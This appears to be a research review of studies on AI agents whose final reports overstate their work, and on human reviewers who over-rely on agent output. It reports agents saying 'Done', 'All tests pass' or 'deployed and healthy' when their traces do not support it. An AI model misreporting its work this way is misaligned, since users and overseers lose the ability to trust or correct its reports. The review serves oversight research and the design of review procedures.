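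In many of the cases that Yang and colleagues describe, the agent had done real work but claimed more than that work supported. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the work to the wrong place and reported "Done", although the change the user wanted had not arrived. Another tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, in 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt. A third reported that a service was "deployed and healthy" after a fix, but it had run the health check on the version from before the fix.

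That last error could also occur in insurance. Suppose a power cut spoils a customer's food before the policy renews, so last year's wording applies. The agent opens this year's wording, finds that it covers spoiled food and writes "cover confirmed". The trace contains a successful lookup, so a reviewer who only asks whether the agent checked the policy will miss the error.

To find out how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues compared each report in a separate sample of 435 with its trace. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. This rate is not comparable with the OverclaimBench rates because it comes from everyday tasks and counts any unfaithful claim, including a simple miscount. The developers were also unusual in choosing to record and publish their sessions. The breakdown into categories has a further bias because it includes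 only errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded.

Developers can discover a wrong report more easily than people who review claims. When software doesn't start, they know at once that the report was wrong, though resolving a report they challenged still took them an average of 4.3 more messages. A reviewer who approves a mistaken refusal gets no such sign unless the household complains.

The study also tested whether an AI model could find the unfaithful claims. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra each report with its trace and simply asked whether it could find any, it caught 59.7%. With a procedure based on the categories above, it caught 87.0%, and 90.9% of its alarms were correct. This is promising for an insurer that keeps full traces, though the researchers caution that their own annotations may share errors with the detector.

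### What the summary leaves out

An agent's final report inevitably omits some of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) used the same SWE-chat collection to measure how much of that work the report includes. The typical session contained 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. When an AI model tried to reconstruct the kinds of action the agent had taken from the report alone, it scored about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

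A report that listed all 59 actions would be useless as a summary, so mentioning only a small share of them isn't a fault in itself. More usefully for reviewers, a report that left out more actions was almost no more likely to signal a problem. Reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

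Many agents state a plan before starting, and on average they abandoned 27.7% of the planned steps. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of the work (a correlation of 0.55). The comparison is coarse because it sorts everything into six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. But it suggests a risk for claims work, where a standard workflow supplies the plan. An agent that skipped the required check of earlier claims could still list that check in its summary.

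Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give examples of unsupported statements from individual sessions. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any of them. Another reported uploading its changes, but the session's trace contained no upload. The researchers also tried to measure how often this happens by having an AI model judge whether the trace supported each statement. On a sample of 99 statements, the model found support for 67%, while a person who read the same traces found support for only 36%, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's overall figure.

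The contrast between this failure and the detector that Yang and colleagues built shows that the reliability of an automatic check depends heavily on its design. If an insurer put an AI checker between the agent and the reviewer, a lenient checker would pass a large share of the unsupported statements while appearing to have verified them.

An accurate summary can still be useless to the person who receives it. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) covers 480 replies from eight models working on research and business projects. An AI reader judged that the person who had asked for the work could not have used 54% of them, and it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Most of the unusable replies referred to material the person had never seen, or used labels the agent had invented. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest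 failure rate, at 30%, and Claude Opus 5 the highest, at 82%. In OverclaimBench, Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports among incomplete runs, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 95%. These results give no reason to think that a report that reads well is more likely to be true, but two models in two unrelated tests are not enough to show that it is less likely.

### Wrong answers from working tools

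An agent can report its work faithfully and still be wrong because a tool gave it bad data. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested whether agents notice such faults. He gave six models 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading, and introduced one fault partway through each. In some trials the tool returned an explicit error, such as a timeout. In others it returned a plausible wrong value, either a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

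Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. Some of the apparent detections of wrong values were probably false alarms, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which the tool had worked correctly. Adding an instruction to check whether each result was as expected did not improve detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6% in the one pair of models that received it.

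Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. The experiment counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it. The models tested (versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3) were not the strongest available in 2026, and newer ones may do better.

If the database in the food claim failed completely, the agent would probably report a failed check. If the database instead returned a peak gust of 60 km/h for an afternoon when the true figure was 95, the agent might well write "no matching event", which would accurately report what it found. Comparing the summary with the trace would not reveal the error, because the two agree. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) describes a benchmark for this problem, in which a tool returns a believable amount attached to the wrong store while the original table still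 holds the correct amount. The reviewer or the agent would have to check the source to find the mistake.

Automatic rules that check only whether an agent used a tool have a related weakness. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies agents that extract figures from datasheets for electronic parts, reports that an agent still passes these checks when it uses its tools on the wrong document. In one test, Claude accurately copied a row from a motor driver's table to support a claim about a different component.

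The trace often contains evidence that something went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. The AI model that did the annotation had the information that every run had failed, which makes contradictions easier to see. The finding is still a reason to give reviewers the trace, but whether people notice such faults when they have the trace is a question for experiments on reviewers.

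### Prior authorization requests that agents should have held back

*Hard to Halt* (Nie, Chung and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that worked for the healthcare provider. They asked health insurers for prior authorization for exome or genome sequencing, which reads large parts of a patient's DNA to diagnose rare diseases. No agent in the study decided a request or prepared a decision for an insurer.

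The researchers built a simulated insurer's website and 836 synthetic patient records. Some records met the requirements, while others had various deficiencies, and the agent should have withheld those requests. Gemini 3 Pro completed 95.45% of its tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 93.67%, but both almost never withheld a deficient request. Gemini 3 Flash withheld 17.33% of them but completed only 56.05% of its tasks, so some of its apparent caution may have been caused by trouble using the website.

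When Nie and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro examine the deficient records outside the browser task, it identified 91% of the issues. They attribute the agent's failures to the browser interaction rather than the model's reasoning. The difference in requests may also explain the result, since the model was asked what was wrong with a record in one case and to submit a form in the other. Under either explanation, the agent's ability to find a problem poorly predicted whether it would stop because of one.

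An insurer's agent, whose job is to produce a staged payment or refusal, may show the same tendency and finish even when a document it needs is missing. The study doesn't test this, and an insurer's agent with an explicit option to return a file as incomplete might behave quite differently. Insurers may also be affected more directly, by receiving more deficient requests from providers that use agents with this tendency.

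### Four faults in a summary

The faults in these studies can be sorted by what went wrong between the agent's work and its summary. The examples below are invented and use the refused claim for A$420 of food, whose summary was "weather check completed, no matching event".

| Fault | In the food claim | What the trace would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Check not done | The agent never queried the weather database | No query |
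| Check done on the wrong input | The agent searched the wrong suburb or the wrong day | A query that doesn't match the claim form |
| Result overstated | One weather station had no data for that afternoon, and the agent wrote "no matching event" | A result narrower than the statement |
| Gap left out | The agent never looked for an outage notice from the electricity company, and didn't mention that it hadn't | Nothing about outages |

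All four faults would produce the same one-line summary as a proper check, so a reviewer who sees only the summary can't tell whether the check was done properly or which fault occurred. With the trace, the easiest fault to find is a check that the agent never made, because a simple program can detect the missing query. Finding a search on the wrong input requires comparing the query with the claim form, and finding an overstated result requires some understanding of what the database's answer means.

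A gap in the agent's checks is harder to spot, because the trace records only what the agent did. A reviewer who doesn't know that electricity companies publish outage notices can't see that the agent failed to check them. The researchers behind OverclaimBench had a complete list of the files, so they could measure gaps exactly. A claim has no such list unless the insurer specifies which sources an agent must consult before it proposes a refusal.

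One statement can contain more than one fault. The agent that claimed to have read 240 proofs after opening only one reported checks it had not made and hid the fact that 239 files were unread. The table does not cover wrong data from a working tool, because the summary reports that data correctly. To catch that error, the reviewer needs a second source, such as another weather station or the household's own account of the storm.

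## Experiments on people given a machine's recommendation

Researchers have often given people a machine's recommendations, made some of them wrong on purpose, and counted how many people followed the wrong ones. A claims reviewer is in the same position when an agent prepares a mistaken refusal. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind with claims adjusters, and none of the experiments described here tested benefit officers or insurers' medical reviewers. The participants were radiologists, other physicians, law students and people recruited online. Their error rates don't transfer to claims work, but it is still useful to know how the recommendations misled them and which remedies helped.

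### How the experiments measure reliance

In a common design, described in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a person answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. If the first answer to a yes-or-no question differs from the advice, there are four possible outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names.

| | Person keeps the first answer | Person switches to the advice |
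|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Advice is right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

If a person's first answer matches the AI's advice, the experiment can't show whether they relied on the AI, because they may have kept their own view.

Simpler measures need only the person's final answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) counts a "detrimental adherence" when someone follows wrong advice and a "detrimental override" when someone rejects right advice. An insurer could use these measures on packages with seeded errors (known faults placed there as a test), even though its reviewers usually don't form their own answer before seeing the agent's.

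Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare because researchers calculate them differently. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measure how often people switched to wrong advice, counting only cases in which their first answer differed from it. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, measure how often the final answer was wrong in all cases with wrong advice.

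Suppose an agent wrongly recommends refusal in 100 food claims. Without the recommendation, the reviewers would have refused 40 of them and paid the other 60. After seeing it, they still refuse the 40 and also refuse 15 of the 60. Over-reliance is then 25% by Srinivasan and Thomason's definition (15 of 60) and 55% by Ma and colleagues' (55 of 100). The 25% measures how far the recommendation changed the reviewers' minds, and subtracting the 55% from 100% gives the insurer's detection rate of 45%.

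### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known result is from breast imaging and predates the agents that insurers now use. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

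| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release by the journal's publisher.

The study had no condition without AI, a limitation that the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade outlet Diagnostic Imaging. The inexperienced readers' 60-percentage-point gap in accuracy may therefore combine a gain from right suggestions with a loss from wrong ones. Each reader also saw the right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms. And because BI-RADS has more than two categories, a reader could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose a wrong category, so the 80.2% of readings that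 were wrong were not necessarily copies of the suggestion.

A smaller study of brain scans did compare readers' performance with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans both ways. On scans where the AI gave a false alarm, inexperienced readers correctly chose "unremarkable" in 63.3% of readings without the AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. With only 30 readings per group, the lack of change among very experienced readers may be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review article, also cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached without AI advice.

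These experiments don't establish how often people reviewing claims would follow a wrong recommendation. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that Dratsch's system was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no clinical consequences. These features could bias the result in either direction. Readers may grow suspicious of a system that makes many errors, so they might follow one that is seldom wrong even more readily. But they may also take more care when their decision affects a real patient.

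The errors also differ. Dratsch and colleagues chose which wrong category to suggest, whereas an agent's mistake might come from searching the wrong suburb, and could be more or less believable than the ones they chose. A claims reviewer can sometimes find out whether the agent is right by opening a document, which a radiologist looking at an ambiguous image cannot do.

People can also miss something because the machine didn't flag it. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This study was small too, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. If the effect also occurs in claims work, a reviewer whose package lists four completed checks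 may be less likely to think of a fifth.

The problem may not be limited to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. That fits the record of the Australian home insurers that relied on poorly supported expert reports.

### Right about the finding, wrong about the action

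A reviewer can judge a package's findings correctly but make the wrong decision about its staged action, or the reverse. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, scored the two decisions separately. When residents put a case in the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI risk estimate, they still changed their plan for the patient to follow that estimate in 19.4% of cases. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in 4.3% of evaluations.

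In the food claim, the equivalent would be a reviewer who believes the household's account of the storm and still lets the refusal letter go out. The residents were trainees who had to propose a plan themselves, so a reviewer who is given a finished letter may behave differently. But an insurer that asked its reviewers only whether the findings looked right would miss this kind of mistake.

### Physicians who answered before seeing the advice

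One possible safeguard is to have people decide before they see the recommendation. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, used this order with 50 US physicians. The physicians watched a video of a patient describing tiredness and shortness of breath after a walk, and answered four multiple-choice questions about the patient's risk and treatment. After each answer, they received help from GPT-4 and could change their answer. For two questions the help was a prepared text, and for the other two the physicians could question the model themselves.

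The average score rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black female patient. Both gains are about 0.7 of a question out of four. Physicians were evidently still willing to change an answer after committing to it.

The trial doesn't show that answering first is better than seeing the advice immediately, because every physician answered first. The researchers randomized only the patient in the video. Every physician also received advice, so part of the gain could have come from reconsidering the question. The researchers planted no wrong advice, so the results show physicians switching to right answers but not how often they would have switched to wrong ones.

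The first question shows how much the benefit depends on the quality of the advice. Only 12% of the physicians initially made the correct choice, which was to send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within two to three days. Much of the overall gain came from this question. Goh and colleagues reported that ChatGPT, as of May 2024, sometimes recommended the stress test too. That advice would usually have matched the physician's own mistake, so answering before seeing it would have given no protection.

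Another trial by Goh's group, which Sánchez reviews, did include physicians without AI. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on diagnostic cases, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians can change their minds in response to good advice, but in this trial those with access to GPT-4 gained little of its advantage.

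### What a first answer costs

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) summarises three earlier tests of having people answer before they see the AI's advice. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, people who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, which is an improvement only where the advice was wrong. Green and Chen found that answering first improved the joint performance of person and machine. Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that force people to think, including answering first, reduced over-reliance more than an explanation did, although participants liked them less.

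Spillner and colleagues asked people online to predict whether university students would drop out. The 283 people in the analysis answered each case before seeing an AI's suggestion, which was right in 11 of 15 cases. Their first answers were right 65.5% of the time and their final answers 72.3%. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored about 73%. Since each case had only two possible answers, the participants must have rejected roughly as many right suggestions as wrong ones, so they corrected some of the AI's errors but added about as many of their own.

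Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction inside one of the AI's explanations, telling participants to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. The researchers concede that they hid it too well, and it was in the easiest case. But in all of those trials the AI's recommendation matched the participant's first answer, and across the study people spent about 46% less time on the second decision when the AI agreed with them. Agreement can also reassure people without new evidence. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who changed only their confidence after seeing the AI's output mostly attributed the change to greater trust in the AI.

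A first answer therefore helps mainly when it differs from the recommendation. A reviewer who remembers the afternoon of the power cut as calm, and leans towards refusal, will probably read little further after seeing "no matching event" in the package. Giving a first answer also takes extra time, because the reviewer has to study the claim form and policy before opening the package. The insurer could reduce this by asking for first answers on only a random sample of claims, though this would protect only those claims.

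### Forced reflection and counter-arguments

Making people engage with an explanation doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, asked participants to predict people's incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with recommendations from models that were 76% and 62% accurate, respectively. One group also had to go through GPT-4's analysis of individual facts, such as a person's education, and mark whether they agreed with it. Another group saw the whole analysis at once. Neither group was significantly more accurate than people who saw only the recommendation.

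This may be because participants were reflecting on a one-sided analysis. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to explain how each fact supported the recommendation, whether or not the recommendation was right. Li and colleagues then built a system that used data on people's past reactions to choose which pieces of the analysis to show. This made people rely less on wrong recommendations and improved their overall accuracy, even counting any correct recommendations they rejected. *First Impressions* (2026) also cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy.

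Ma and colleagues measured the drawbacks of showing people counter-arguments. In their experiment, 140 people sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. On their own, they were right around 80% of the time. After giving a first answer, some participants saw the AI's recommendation and the words it was based on. Others had a "devil's advocate", which highlighted evidence against their answer, even if the AI had chosen the same category, and pointed to an alternative. A third group had an "analyzer", which showed evidence for and against every category and recommended none.

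When the AI was right only 65% of the time, participants with the devil's advocate or the analyzer made fewer mistakes on the items that the AI had wrong. But the devil's advocate also led to more mistakes on the items that the AI had right. When the AI was right 90% of the time, the plain recommendation produced the highest accuracy, and both alternatives led to more mistakes on the items it had right. (Participants with a devil's advocate never saw the AI's own answer, so some of them missed good advice without exactly rejecting it.)

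An insurer's agent might well be more accurate than its reviewers on routine food claims. In that case, attaching a counter-argument to every package could cause more errors than it prevents. A counter-argument makes more sense for staged refusals, where a missed error usually does more harm than a needless check.

### Explanations that depend on the reviewer's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tried giving people a counter-argument only when they trusted the AI a great deal, and a supporting argument only when they trusted it little. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw the AI's advice, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

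Doctors' trust in the AI predicted both kinds of mistake. When they disagreed with the AI, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

When trust was above 8, the system added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong, and over-reliance in these cases fell by 10% to 23%, depending on the task. When trust was below 5, the system explained why its answer might be right, and rejection of right advice fell by 13% to 31%. The sum of the two error rates also fell each time, so any increase in rejection of right advice caused by the counter-arguments was smaller than the fall in over-reliance.

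Giving everyone the same arguments all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate, and when the AI was overconfident, high-trust participants did worse with constant counter-arguments than with none. A ten-second wait before the final answer also reduced over-reliance among laypeople with high trust and lowered the sum of the two error rates. When trust was low, showing a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help.

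In a further test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, high-trust participants still accepted 42.4% of the wrong answers they had initially disagreed with, down from 56.4%. Low-trust participants still rejected 44.4% of the right ones, down from 65.1%.

A claims office would struggle to copy this method. The participants learned the correct answer within seconds, but Srinivasan and Thomason note that people in most real settings do not. A reviewer may trust the agent mainly because no one has complained, and a high trust score would then mean something different from what it meant in the experiment. The insurer would also have to ask reviewers how much they trust the agent after each package, because the researchers' attempts to infer trust from people's behaviour mostly failed.

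General training may not be an adequate substitute. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. Those who received advice with planted errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The training did not remove the effect of the errors, and whether it reduced the effect is unknown because the trial had no untrained group.

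### Law students with cited recommendations

The experiment closest to claims work comes from debt collection. When a person sued over a debt does not respond, an American court can rule for the creditor by default after checking the paperwork. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports that defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases at the Los Angeles court studied. If the reviewer misses something, usually no defendant will object, as when a household doesn't contest a refused claim.

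The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 real cases, with about 55 pages of documents per case. A randomly chosen group also had an AI assistant that recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" for each legal requirement and quoted the relevant passages. These students could open the quoted passages on the original page.

Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and spent 12.8 seconds less on each. They rejected 94% of the requests for too much money, compared with 61% among students without it, although there were only 18 such requests. They also made fewer needless rejections. Their rejections on whether the creditor had proved the last payment date and sued in time were justified 57% of the time, compared with 41% for students without the assistant.

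Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but on several requirements they also accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. The students were new to the task and had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's attorneys average about four. When time ran out, the software marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied, which may have counted against the unaided group because they were slower.

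Worledge and colleagues suggest that assistance works best where a person can verify an answer faster than they could produce it. The time savings were largest on requirements that meant searching many pages for one fact. Quotations would help less with a refusal based on "no matching event", since there is no passage to quote.

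## Experiments on people checking an agent's record of its work

An insurer can make more of an agent's errors visible by giving reviewers the agent's trace, or a rearranged version of it, along with a one-line summary. Reviewers still have to find those errors, and several research groups have recently observed people trying to do so. Participants checked the work of agents that looked up prices, filled shopping carts or wrote code, but none reviewed insurance or benefit claims. Their task was still closer to reviewing claims than reading mammograms is, because most participants received finished work with a record of the steps behind it and had to decide whether to accept it.

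### Errors in a long list of steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an experimental interface for an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

The standard display shows the task, the agent's plan, a line of text for each action and a short summary after each group of actions. Screenshots appear alongside, and clicking an icon next to an action shows its screenshot. A final summary gives the answer. The display is not strictly a trace, because it mixes recorded screenshots with the agent's own descriptions of what it did.

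In the first study, participants had the agent work on three tasks at once: putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, saving every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to a file, and working out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza attempts, 5 of 10 recipe attempts and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts. Each wrong result was a failure by both the agent and the person, so these figures don't measure how often people caught the agent's errors, but they show what people overlooked.

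In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Only two participants noticed that, one because the system asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The text listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

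Many participants read the final answer first and opened the steps only if something in the answer looked unlikely. This saves time, but it misses errors that produce a plausible answer. "No matching event" is an ordinary result for a weather check, so a claims reviewer with the same habit would not open the steps even if that result was wrong. One participant did notice that the agent was not using the official website, but still decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

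Participants also found the display long and repetitive, and hard to pick up again after doing something else.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes in sequence. The Citation design gave the answer with a brief justification, in which underlined phrases opened the relevant screenshots. The Specification replaced the sequence of steps with a checklist of requirements for a correct answer (for example, a search for Friday trains must have Friday selected) and a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

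Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the answers to completed tasks were correct. The full step display stayed available next to each design.

| Design | Right verdict on wrong answers | Right verdict on all answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

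The ranking is only suggestive. Each design had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the Specification may have had easier tasks. Participants were also thinking aloud, which inflated the times.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." The Flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but not how well the agent carried out each one. The one-line summary in the invented food claim has the same effect. It lists what a good handler would do, which is to check the policy, confirm cover and then look up the weather, but these steps would look just as sensible if the agent had looked up the wrong suburb.

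Several participants felt lost in the Specification, which left out the agent's process. Participants went back to the full step display eight times with the Specification, compared with four times with the Flowchart and twice with the Citation design. One participant preferred the Specification because it was the only design that showed what the agent could not find.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

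The final design combined the checklist with the step display. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the matching step and highlighted the relevant part of the screenshot.

Twelve new participants each judged eight completed tasks, half with the standard display and half with the new one. Two of the four answers in each half were wrong. Participants could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task. For each task, they answered yes or no when asked if the result was correct, then rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

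Accuracy was 72.9% with the standard display (35 of 48 verdicts correct) and 77.1% with the new one (37 of 48). The counts in the first two rows below, which show how those verdicts divide between right and wrong answers, were calculated from the published averages.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
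| Time taken when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new display did not raise the detection rate. The small gain in accuracy came from two fewer needless rejections. Participants caught errors about 40 seconds sooner with the new display, but with so few people the true effect could be zero. The rise in confidence on missed errors is the only effect whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and it barely does.

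With the standard display, participants were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, but with the new display they were about equally sure of both. Their doubts changed nothing in the experiment because they had to choose yes or no, but a claims reviewer can return a package or escalate it, and doubt is the usual reason for doing so. Suppose an insurer asks for a second look whenever a reviewer's confidence is below 4, the middle of the scale. Participants' average confidence in the errors they missed was below 4 with the standard display but not with the new one, so the new display would make it more likely that a wrong package goes out without a second look.

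The change is also hard to notice. A manager who introduced the new display would find that reviewers worked faster, felt more confident and were no less accurate, and might reasonably decide that the insurer needed fewer second checks.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed to the false confidence. They had placed the ticks by hand according to the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a tick. This was realistic, because a real product would also have to base its ticks on the agent's record. In the food claim, such a product would put a green tick beside the weather check even if the agent had searched the wrong suburb.

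Participants tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. All of them felt on at least one task that the agent hadn't been thorough enough. One said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." Nothing on the screen showed whether the agent's search had been complete.

Accuracy may have been similar with both displays because many participants used the open browser to redo the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. If so, accuracy would be lower with both displays outside the laboratory, and the study doesn't show with which display it would fall more.

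Programmers can also be confident in an agent's work while missing its faults. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants readily recognised faulty code when the failure was visible. They remained highly confident even when there were silent defects, which they often missed because they ran only generic checks, never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault, or misread that evidence.

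Dissanayake and colleagues had interviewed 12 regular AI users beforehand, one of whom recalled that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it" and prompted more checking. Claim packages rarely contain such a clear warning, so most errors that a claims reviewer faces are silent.

### Live evidence in HANSEL

Grunde-McLaughlin's studies gave people displays to read, while Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, tried giving them the agent's web pages to use. They first examined 96 web-agent runs by hand. An average run had about 12 steps over five pages, but a person needed only about three steps and two pages to trace how the agent had reached its answer. The rest was navigation, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

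HANSEL's software first converts the agent's log into a standard list of steps, each with what the agent observed, its reasoning, its action and the web address. A language model (GPT-5.4) then uses the user's request, the agent's answer and this list to pick out the pages and passages that the answer depends on. Finally, HANSEL reopens those pages live, replays the agent's actions to restore its search terms, filters and sorting, and highlights the key passages in red. The user can click, scroll or change a filter on the live pages.

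In one test case, the agent was supposed to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but had searched in Highland Park. HANSEL opens the results page with "Highland Park" still in the search box, and the user can replace it with "Detroit" to see the right list. An ordinary source link opens the property site's default page, and the user has to guess which city and price filter the agent chose.

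A refusal for "no matching event" has no record to link to. A search page with its settings preserved could help, because it would at least show the reviewer the suburb and date that produced the empty result.

Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL on 14 people recruited at a university. Each person checked eight agent answers, four right and four wrong, with up to five minutes for each. They used HANSEL for half of the answers and a comparison interface for the other half, which showed the agent's response with links to the pages it had visited. Both interfaces also included the full list of the agent's steps. Participants had to submit the correct answer, not just judge the agent's, so anyone who spotted an error but couldn't fix it was counted as wrong.

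| | Answer with source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions, all answers | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Correct submissions, agent right | 89.3% | 96.4% |
| Correct submissions, agent wrong | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Average time on correct submissions | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The reductions in time and in the effort participants reported were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. On the wrong answers, 19 of 28 submissions were correct, compared with 17 of 28.

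Screen recordings show that participants with source links spent time moving between the agent's answer and their own browser, often repeating the agent's steps by hand. They finished half of their correct trials without leaving the interface when they used HANSEL, but only 2 of 42 when they used source links. Some participants used the evidence pages to start their own investigation. Others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps and accepted the answer without examining those steps closely, which resembles the "reasonable process" judgements in the flowchart study.

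Confidence rose here too, by more than a point. Zhang and colleagues don't report confidence separately for right and wrong submissions, so it's unclear how much of the increase was justified.

HANSEL also adds a step where errors can go unnoticed. The language model found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered necessary. About one in six of the passages it selected was invalid, sometimes because it had treated its own reasoning as text on the page. It also drops abandoned lines of search, as instructed, which removes a lot of clutter. But if a claims agent had found a storm warning on one site, failed to load the details and moved on to a database with no record of the storm, the reviewer would most need to see the abandoned page.

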